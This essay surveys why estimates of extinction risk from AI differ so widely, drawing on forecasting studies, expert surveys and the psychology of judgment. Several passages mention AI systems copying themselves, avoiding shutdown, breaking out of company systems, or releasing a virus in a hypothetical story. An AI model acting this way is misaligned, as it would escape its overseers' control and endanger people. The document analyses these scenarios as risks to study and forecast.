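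Even a long record of smaller disasters may not be enough to estimate the risk of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal gives the example of terrorism. Researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years, and the death tolls follow a regular curve that one could extend to the whole human population. But the deadliest attack on record killed about 3,000 people. An attack that caused extinction would have to be more than two million times as deadly, and we can't tell from the data whether the curve still holds at that scale.

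A tested theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases, as the theory of orbits does for asteroid impacts. A 2022 estimate of the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century was about 1 in 300 million. No comparable theory describes how AI systems more capable than people would behave.

The remaining support for a forecast is the forecaster's record. Checking the calibration of someone's 10% forecasts takes a few dozen of them, but checking their one-in-a-million forecasts would take millions. Karger thinks part of the skill of estimating small probabilities can still be tested. Researchers can ask people how likely an American is to die from a bee sting, compare their answers with mortality data, and learn which ways of asking produce the most accurate answers. His colleagues' early results suggest that some formats work better than others. This research could improve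 survey questions about rare events, but it can't show whether anyone understands what a superintelligence would do.

Shendruk adds that combining experts' guesses only turns many baseless numbers into one. That is too strong as a general rule, because individual errors often cancel out in a large group. But they don't cancel if everyone errs in the same direction, and the experiment with percentages and odds shows how easily that can happen. Surveying a million graduates instead of 912 would have measured the effect of the answer format more precisely without removing it.

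Other parts of her case are weaker. She argues that experts guess no better than anyone else, and quotes Grace and colleagues' admission that AI researchers are not accurate forecasters across the questions they were asked. But Grace and colleagues end the same discussion by calling those researchers some of the best-placed people to make educated guesses about AI. She observes that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong, but people can only look back on such predictions if all of them have failed. She also changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which cuts his ten years to about four.

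Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies to skeptics' estimates. If no reference class, theory or record supports 10%, none supports LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% either. Someone who accepts the argument should distrust every precise number, but the argument alone doesn't give them reason to think the danger is small.

### Can anyone do without a number?

The usual reply to these critics is that people who have to make decisions can't avoid the question by refusing to give a number. AI Impacts argues that policies are implicitly large bets on guesses about the future, so the choice is between open guesses and unacknowledged ones. Karger makes a similar point about congressional hearings on AI, where speakers assume that the risk is big enough to matter but rarely say how big.

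Suppose a government is normally willing to spend $1 million to save a life, and could spend $10 billion on a precaution that would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI. At that rate, eight billion lives are worth $8,000 trillion, so the precaution is worth its price if the risk is above about 1 in 80,000. A minister who accepts these figures but rejects the precaution is implicitly betting that the risk is lower than that. This threshold is far below the graduates' 2% and far above their 1 in 30 million.

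The reply succeeds, but it proves less than people who quote P(doom) figures sometimes want. The minister's decision shows whether she puts the probability above or below 1 in 80,000. It doesn't commit her to 3% or 12%, and she can reasonably say that the evidence supports no figure that exact. AI Impacts likewise recommends treating researchers' forecasts as rough estimates, which are a better reason to study the problem urgently than to act on the precise numbers. This leaves open how governments should decide when they can't trust the probabilities.

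### Reading a P(doom)

If one person estimates 5% and another 10%, the difference means very little, since changing a few words in the question produced a gap that size among AI researchers. A difference between one in a million and 30% is much more likely to reflect real disagreement, particularly if both people can explain it.

Comparisons are more reliable when everyone has answered the same question in the same format. AI Impacts has used nearly identical questions since 2016, so changes in the answers are unlikely to come from the wording. The tournament's experts and superforecasters also answered the same questions in the same format, so the eightfold gap between their medians for 2100 is harder to attribute to phrasing. The format could still explain part of the gap if superforecasters are less inclined than experts to write 3% when they mean "very unlikely".

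Experts can check their estimates by rephrasing them. Someone who says 10% could ask whether she would still say "one in ten" if the figure were listed beside an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, which is about one in a hundred. Someone who says one in a million could ask whether he would expect to be wrong only once in a million judgements based on evidence this thin. If rephrasing changes either expert's answer, the range between the old and new answers describes that expert's belief better than the original figure does.

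## Why does the disagreement survive long discussion?

Wording might explain a gap between 5% and 10%, but hardly one between 0.1% and 25%. Perhaps people that far apart have never properly listened to each other's arguments. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had not fully considered the main arguments for AI risk, or that the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. If so, estimates should move closer once both sides have enough time and a reason to listen.

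The Forecasting Research Institute studied this disagreement in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants they recruited. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and all 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended or approved the concerned participants.

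The study defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people alive, or a world economy of under $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI permanently runs the world while billions of people live on would not count.

The participants argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. The skeptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. The median skeptic put in 80 hours of work, and the median concerned participant put in 31. Over the eight weeks, the skeptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

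### Why a few people moved

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but rarely because of the skeptics' arguments. Three of the six said they lowered theirs because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously during the project, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. A fourth, who went from 65% to 55%, partly credited the discussions but had mostly moved probability to futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone, which the study did not count.

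Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. One went from 0.4% to 1.1% after considering a period in which AIs would be gaining control over people without yet being clearly superior to them. Another realized that their forecast was already too low, because they saw a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upward. They raised it tenfold, then tenfold again "with frankly very little in the way of logic", and ended at one in a million.

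### Did the two sides understand each other?

After the project, the organizers asked all participants for the best arguments on both sides, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. Concerned participants described the skeptics' views that extinction would take many unlikely steps, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. Skeptics described the concerned group's worries about fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, and the pressure on companies to be careless.

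A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the concerned group's list began with the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and that this claim was missing from the skeptics' version. The skeptics may have understood each argument for danger without seeing why the concerned group treats disaster as the default.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe their evidence against misunderstanding as "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, partly because there were only 22 participants. The skeptics had also discussed AI risk for months in the tournament and still put the risk below 1%, so anyone the arguments could easily persuade would probably not have qualified. The concerned participants had firm views too, and several worked on AI safety professionally. The study shows that people with settled opinions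 can understand each other and still disagree, but not how the same discussions would affect someone undecided.

### How to score a crux

Perhaps the two sides expected different things in the next few years. If so, some event before 2030 should bring them closer together. The organizers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for such events, or cruxes, and turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four.

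A crux is valuable to someone if it has a real chance of happening and would change her mind if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance of some good news by 2030. If it comes, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two possible estimates have to average out to the one she holds now:

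0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If they averaged out to 20%, she should already have lowered her estimate to 20%.

The score measures how much she expects to learn. When an estimate moves from *p* to *q*, the gain in information is

*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

With logarithms to base ten, the fall from 25% to 6.2% scores 0.054 and the rise to 29.7% scores 0.0025. Weighting these by their probabilities, 20% and 80%, gives about 0.013. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.244, so this crux is about 5% as informative. The score is low because, although the news could cut her estimate by three-quarters, she thinks there is an 80% chance that it won't come, and then her estimate will rise by less than five percentage points.

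Rosenberg and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate a typical result. The best question in the study was worth about 5% of a crystal ball to the median concerned participant and about 10% to the median skeptic.

Among the questions about events before 2030, each group would learn most from whether people like themselves changed their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers said their own estimates had halved, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic wouldn't change theirs. The skeptics would learn most from whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster put the risk at 5% or more. If so, the median skeptic would raise their estimate to 1%.

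Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants saw a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign that important new evidence had turned up, so being swayed by it need not mean blindly following their own side. But this doesn't help the two sides agree on a test, because it doesn't specify what that evidence would be. Several concrete, much-discussed events, such as US economic growth above 4% a year or a legal requirement to test AI systems before release, would not have changed the median estimate in either group.

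### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

A question can inform one person without bringing two people closer together, so the organizers also scored how much each question would narrow the gap between a skeptic and a concerned participant. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The highest-scoring question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median skeptic gave it 1%.

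Out of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, the pair with the median score on this question were two people whom the study calls Blake and Yael. This is how their estimates of existential catastrophe would change:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
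| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Finding the abilities would worry both of them, but Yael much more, so they would end up further apart. They would move closer only if the abilities weren't found and Yael became a little less worried. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the study combines into 22%. Using that probability, the expected gap is a little under 22 points, barely less than the original 22.7. On the study's logarithmic scale, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%, which is the source of the often-quoted 5%.

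Blake would hardly move either way. The median skeptic would move much more, from 0.1% to 1%, but thought the finding so unlikely that it barely affects the expected gap. Some of this is unavoidable. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to later holding an estimate of 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%. So skeptics who don't expect to change their minds much are not necessarily being stubborn.

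The break-outs of summer 2026 are the kind of real-world demonstration the skeptics said they wanted, but they don't settle this crux. To settle it, an evaluator would have to conclude that models can also plan their own replication and survive attempts to shut them down, and breaking into a company's computers doesn't show that they can do either.

Even a clear "yes" from METR might not lead the two sides to agree. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that people's expectations affect how they imagine such an event. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may picture a system holding out against a powerful government, while a skeptic pictures one that meets the criteria only on a technicality. Concerned experts and LeCun reacted to the break-outs in opposite ways, which fits this pattern.

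These scores also depend on people predicting their own future changes of mind, which they may not do well. One question asked about two AI-caused disasters before 2030, the later one much larger. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the chance of existential catastrophe at 37% if such disasters happened. When the group spent about an hour on the same question, the median was 17%, below the 25% they had started from. Concerned participants also tended to expect new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered them within weeks because policymakers had started paying attention. The real effect of events before 2030 could be much larger or smaller than 5%.

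### Agreement about the next thousand years

The two groups agreed about more than their risk estimates suggest. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outdo people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how soon AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Skeptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

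The organizers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical human well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

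(The skeptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each is a separate median.)

The concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome within a thousand years at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. This is good evidence that the skeptics did not think AI was harmless. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". But much of the agreement comes from including milder disasters and extending the forecast by nine centuries, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown they can forecast technology well over such long periods.

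The groups' disagreement about extinction this century had not narrowed. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the median skeptic gave about 0.02%. They also disagreed about catastrophes that some people might survive. The concerned group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32%, and the skeptics' was 1%.

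### What each side counts as evidence

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the two groups differ most deeply in beliefs that are not about AI. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone, because humanity has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years and the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside something smarter than they are, because humans wiped out large mammals on most continents when they arrived.

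Teshi, a concerned participant, described how the two sides' default assumptions affect their estimates. Skeptics multiply the probabilities of all the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, and get a small chance of extinction. Concerned people multiply the probabilities of all the things that must go right for humanity to survive, and get a small chance of survival. Both multiply correctly, but they disagree about what will happen if nobody does anything special, and arguing about any single step doesn't change those assumptions.

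The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas skeptics wanted real examples. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One wondered whether concerned people trust such arguments in general or only about AI, which would look like special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because all the precedents count against the prediction. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade people who have good forecasting records is strong evidence that an argument is weak.

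The third reader's point is reasonable, but the study is a poor test of it. The organizers chose these skeptics partly because the arguments had not persuaded them, so it is unsurprising that most remained unpersuaded. Rosenberg and colleagues don't claim to know why people prefer one kind of evidence to another, but they mention training, personality, social incentives and motivated reasoning as possible reasons.

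### Is it a matter of unfamiliarity?

People who worry about existential risk from AI often suspect that skeptics don't know the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for evidence of this in a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academics. The experts rated their familiarity with several technical terms and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

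The answers formed two clusters. In the "tool" cluster, people who agreed that future AIs will have no goals of their own also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off AIs that misbehave. In the "agent" cluster, people who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But some people held views from both clusters. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

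Experts who knew less about AI safety were less worried. The better they knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any aim gives an AI reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. Only 15% of those familiar with the term "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people, thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

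The paper's abstract exaggerates how little experts know. It says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew at least a fair amount about it. About 16% knew a little, and the remaining 63% had at most heard of it.

Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the survey supports this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so either answer accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. About 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers, who were far more worried than everyone else and knew their field's vocabulary. They could have produced much of the correlation even if familiarity made no difference among the others.

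Worry about AI could also lead people to read about AI safety, which is the same kind of selection that raises estimates among AI safety leaders. Familiarity and concern would then go together even if reading never changed anyone's mind.

Knowing an idea is also different from knowing its name. About half of Field's experts agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most of them barely knew the term for it. Skeptics could also use unfamiliarity to explain away the views of the most concerned participants, who were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts. The 2023 collaboration is a better test of whether unfamiliarity explains skepticism, because its skeptics spent weeks studying the case for concern and most still put the risk well below 1%.

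Field also ran a small experiment in which participants read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but not enough to show that the texts had any effect. Field takes this as a sign that people hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. An equally plausible explanation is that experts sensibly don't revise their opinions much after reading for less than five minutes. Only 87 people remained by that stage, roughly 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed anything short of a large effect.

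### Newcomers at a public talk

A longer event did seem to change people's minds. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed the arguments for 35 minutes with a moderator who raised objections, and then took questions. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 89 people answered the same survey before and after. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similar rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most people didn't change their answer at all. Those who did were mainly the ones who had known least about the subject:

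| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

(One other person had heard nothing about it before.)

This fits the idea that argument works best on people who are still undecided. Rosenberg and colleagues studied people with long-held opinions, who were more like those in the bottom rows of this table, where few people changed their views. The experts' apparent shift in the other direction means little because it comes from two people.

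It is less clear that the newcomers moved because the argument was good. There was no control group and no talk by a skeptic, so they might have moved just as far in the opposite direction after hearing someone like LeCun. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who is one of the paper's two authors. Nobody reported asking them again a month later. Their confidence in their answers also rose more than anyone else's after about an hour of hearing mainly one side, which is a reason for caution.

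The Harvard answers also count against the theory that skeptics are merely uninformed. Before the event, people who knew a lot about the subject did not give significantly higher risk estimates than those who knew little, though this self-selected audience isn't typical.

### Researchers inside and outside the companies

People who know AI well can also disagree because they work in different places. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that can do AI research. Many concerned experts expect such AI to lead to runaway progress, and 20 of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take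 new ideas to overcome.

Each side had an explanation for the other's view. One former company researcher said that insiders had watched objections to rapid progress fail year after year. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and a PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". More skeptical participants pointed out that companies that depend on investors have reason to exaggerate. Some company researchers added that believers tend to leave universities for companies. If so, the gap in opinion between universities and companies could grow without anyone changing their mind.

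With only 25 interviews and no random sampling, the exact proportions matter less than the reasons people gave. Field and colleagues asked what evidence would change participants' minds, and 22 of the 25 interviews contain an answer. Some named the length of the tasks that AI can complete alone, and one professor suggested an AI that could write 10,000 lines of code without an error. These are better tests than waiting for one's colleagues to change their minds, because both sides can check them. It is unclear whether people would keep to them, since Field and colleagues interviewed each person only once. The concerned participants in 2023 had said that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, shortly before new policies led some of them to change those estimates.

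## What besides evidence leads people to dismiss or accept the danger?

Timothy Gowers avoided the subject of AI risk because he feared that believing in the danger might oblige him to act. He worried that he would come to believe there was a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years, and then have to look his one-year-old grandson in the face while doing little about it. He had avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* in the same way. Someone told him that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian, so he never read it and kept eating meat.

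Instead of reading about AI risk, Gowers relied on the objections that occur to most people in the first few minutes. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which was never released. His main argument in it was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He pictures a debate like this as a stack of layers, with first thoughts at the bottom, the standard replies above them, and the replies to those replies higher still. He is disheartened when climate change deniers repeat bottom-layer arguments whose answers anyone could find in seconds, and he came to see that his own arguments about AI had been on the same level.

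In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) attributes his earlier view of AI risk to "motivated reasoning", saying he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book about losing control of AI. He understood it "intellectually" but changed nothing, because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two it had impressed him, and he came to expect human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

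Both men are recalling their own past, and both moved toward concern. Someone who had moved the other way might remember being swept up in a panic. Bengio also had new evidence, because ChatGPT was better than he had expected, so his change of mind doesn't prove that his 2019 view was unreasonable. Still, the two accounts show that intelligent people can hold an opinion about extinction for reasons unrelated to how likely it is.

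### Looking away

Economists have produced something like Gowers's avoidance in the laboratory. In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang let players choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When players could see that a stranger would get $1 if they took the $6 and $5 if they took the $5, 74% took the $5. Other players saw only their own payoffs but could reveal the stranger's with a free click, and 44% of them didn't click. In 2023 Linh Vu and colleagues pooled similar experiments with more than 6,500 participants and found that 40% avoided the information. A researcher who came to believe in a serious risk of extinction could lose far more than a dollar, which makes avoidance more tempting. But her own life would also be at stake, which gives her a reason to look that the players didn't have.

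Motivated reasoning affects people who do look at the evidence. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a book chapter published in 2008, cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's description of it. People ask whether the evidence *allows* them to believe a conclusion they like, but whether it *compels* them to believe one they dislike. Yudkowsky's main example is a study by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more effort attacking arguments they disagreed with and, when they could, chose sources that shared their views. The politically knowledgeable were the most prone to both.

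Taber and Lodge also reported that reading both sides made students' opinions more extreme, but that finding has held up less well. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three large survey experiments, one of them on gun control, and found no such effect. People tended to move a little in the direction of the evidence, whatever they had believed before. So motivated reasoning may well make experts slower to change their minds, but there is much less reason to think that good evidence makes them disagree more.

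Optimism about their own plans may also lead people to dismiss the danger. Yudkowsky describes a study in which psychology students predicted when they would finish their theses, both as they expected things to go and if everything went as badly as possible. They took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had expected and 7 more than in their worst case. People at an AI company who expect to solve alignment before they build superintelligence could be making the same mistake. But the same optimism could also make them think superintelligence is closer than it is, and so raise their estimate of the danger in the next decade. Yudkowsky once gave a 90% chance that AI would be developed between 2005 and 2025, most likely in 2018, but by 2006 he was calling this "complete gibberish".

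### Disasters too large to feel

Three groups of people once said how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The groups' averages were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. Yudkowsky thinks it extends to human lives, and that people are hardly more determined to prevent a hundred million deaths than ten million.

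Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people see extinction as a different kind of disaster. They asked 1,251 British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. About 84% ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the gap was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who invented a version of this question, thought the second gap was greater, because only extinction also destroys the whole future. Different participants saw different versions of the question, and the researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans.

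| Version of the question | Britain: second gap greater | US: second gap greater |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Most of these findings replicated. In the US, though, the difference between sterility and death was too small to rule out chance. Oxford students answered only the first and last versions, and 37% thought the second gap was greater in the first version, compared with 77% in the last. Participants seem to focus on the immediate deaths, so a catastrophe with survivors looks nearly as bad to them as one without. People who don't share Parfit's view aren't necessarily mistaken, since philosophers disagree about how much the loss of future generations matters.

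The experiment measures how bad people think extinction would be, and a person can think it uniquely terrible but practically impossible. The results may help explain why someone who accepts a 5% risk does nothing about it, but they can't explain why LeCun puts the risk below 0.01%.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found, like Schubert and colleagues, that most people think extinction would be bad. The median American put the chance of extinction within a hundred years at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. But the median American said the chance would have to be 30% before preventing extinction became society's very highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

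Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. They asked half of 1,000 Americans to think first about a risk to a single city of a million people. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't lead participants to give extinction higher priority relative to causes such as healthcare and education. In another experiment, a short course in multiplying probabilities by consequences didn't change priorities either, although most participants passed the practice problems.

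Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be more or less fixed. The percentages may also never have meant much. The college graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment also put extinction at 5%, but their median fell to 1 in 15 million when the form of the question changed. If people use "5%" to mean roughly "unlikely" and "30%" to mean "likely enough to worry about", we shouldn't expect a change in one number to change their view of what governments should do.

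### Stories that persuade and stories that put people off

Skeptics often point out that the danger sounds like a film. Lajoie and Sridhar begin *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* by calling it a "well-known Hollywood plotline", and LeCun has dismissed AI rule over humanity as science fiction. Bengio replies that nuclear power and spaceflight were science fiction before anyone achieved them. Screenwriters pick plots because they are exciting, so a plot's popularity is very little evidence of whether it could happen. Yudkowsky worries about the opposite effect, in which journalists bring up *The Terminator* almost as if it were a historical precedent. He adds that films in which someone saves the world may falsely reassure people. He extrapolates both claims from experiments in which irrelevant numbers influenced people's guesses, so they are only a reasonable suspicion about films.

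There is better evidence that vivid detail makes an event seem more likely. In the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group about a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a break in relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, though two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone. This is the conjunction fallacy, and Yudkowsky notes that it has survived many attempts to explain it away. People make related errors even when deciding how much to pay. Business students about to visit Bangkok offered an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home and $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip, which includes the flight home.

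A story in which an AI copies itself to a rented server, hires a laboratory by email and releases a virus can seem more believable with each added detail, even though each one makes it less likely. The same is true of a reassuring story in which a small accident alarms the public, governments pass strict laws and engineers fix the fault in time.

People also tend to overestimate the chance that several likely things will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will. If seven independent events each have a 90% chance, the chance that all seven happen is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If each has only a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. So people will tend to overrate the risk of extinction if they imagine it as one long chain of probable steps, and underrate it if they think of many separate, improbable ways it could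 happen. The participants in the 2023 collaboration disagreed about which view was right, so this bias could have raised or lowered their estimates.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports two experiments on how warnings about AI affect readers. Some of the 10,800 British and American participants read five news items about AI threatening humanity, others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. On a five-point scale of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe, the warnings raised the average answer by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the repeat. On a ten-point scale in the repeat, the rise was too small to be sure of. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent drop in concern about harms such as bias and misinformation, although critics often say that talk of extinction distracts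 people from them. The experiments didn't test whether such talk changes how legislators divide their time.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used longer texts. Of the 815 American participants, 97 read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI, and their views shifted substantially. The rest read neutral explanations of AI, some of which described it in human terms ("how they think and make the decisions they do") while others avoided such language. The human terms made little or no difference, which counts against the theory that people fear AI because writers make it sound like a person.

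A change of opinion after reading a frightening text is not necessarily a bias. Some readers might have been right to change their minds, because the articles contained arguments and facts that may have been new to them, as well as alarming language. Both experiments tested members of the public and measured their opinions immediately after reading.

There is less evidence that people simply enjoy predicting the end of the world. *Existential risk?*, a skeptical commentary from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, endorses the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that every new technology sets off a "predictable moral panic". Its examples, which include fears that elevators would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies, come from a website that collects groundless fears. They therefore show that such fears are common, but not what share of warnings about technology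 turn out to be groundless. If doom stories have a special appeal, that would explain why they spread, whether or not one of them is true.

### The company people keep

The Harvard audience that heard Nate Soares speak in March 2026 shows how much self-selection can matter. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement in 2023, as did only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. AI progress in the two or three years between the surveys and the talk may explain some of the gap, but much of it is probably due to people already worried about AI being more likely to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

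Selection also affects values. Schubert and colleagues put the plain version of their question to people who had named existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who ranked the outcomes in the usual order, 24 (86%) thought the second gap was greater, compared with 23% of the British public. These respondents may have joined the cause because they already held this view, or learned it from people they met there.

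People also adopt the conclusions of others in their group. The most common comment on *Will AI end everything?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference about estimating the risk, was that listeners felt they could now think about the question themselves "rather than deferring". Deferring can be sensible. Gowers reconsidered partly because he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him. But it is a mistake to count borrowed opinions as independent ones. If ten colleagues all say 20%, and nine of them got the figure from the tenth, a newcomer has heard only one independent estimate. The same is true in a university department where everyone finds the subject silly because everyone else does.

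A classic experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley suggests how strongly calm people can influence others. The researchers let smoke seep into a room under a door. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported it. When three unsuspecting people were in the room together, someone reported it 38% of the time, and a person sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10% of the time. People in doubt looked at the others, who were also trying to look unworried. Yudkowsky suggests this is one reason so few people act on existential risks. Frightened colleagues might make people overreact in the same way, but Latané and Darley didn't test that.

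Groups also reward agreement. Academics who talk about runaway AI progress may risk ridicule. Someone who announced that the risk was 0.1% might get a similar reception in an organization that exists to prevent extinction, and would also be questioning whether everyone's job there is needed.

### Money and careers

Financial interest is the easiest explanation, and people on each side use it against the other. Both can find support in Bengio's letter. He argues that shareholders, profits and the race with competitors push the heads of AI companies to go faster than their own warnings would justify. He also reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, and that he has a plan to secure "billions more". He tells researchers that LawZero and similar organizations need people like them. Bengio's career, which once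 depended on thinking AI was safe enough, now depends on thinking it isn't. His concern came before LawZero, so the money doesn't make him insincere, but it would make returning to his old view harder.

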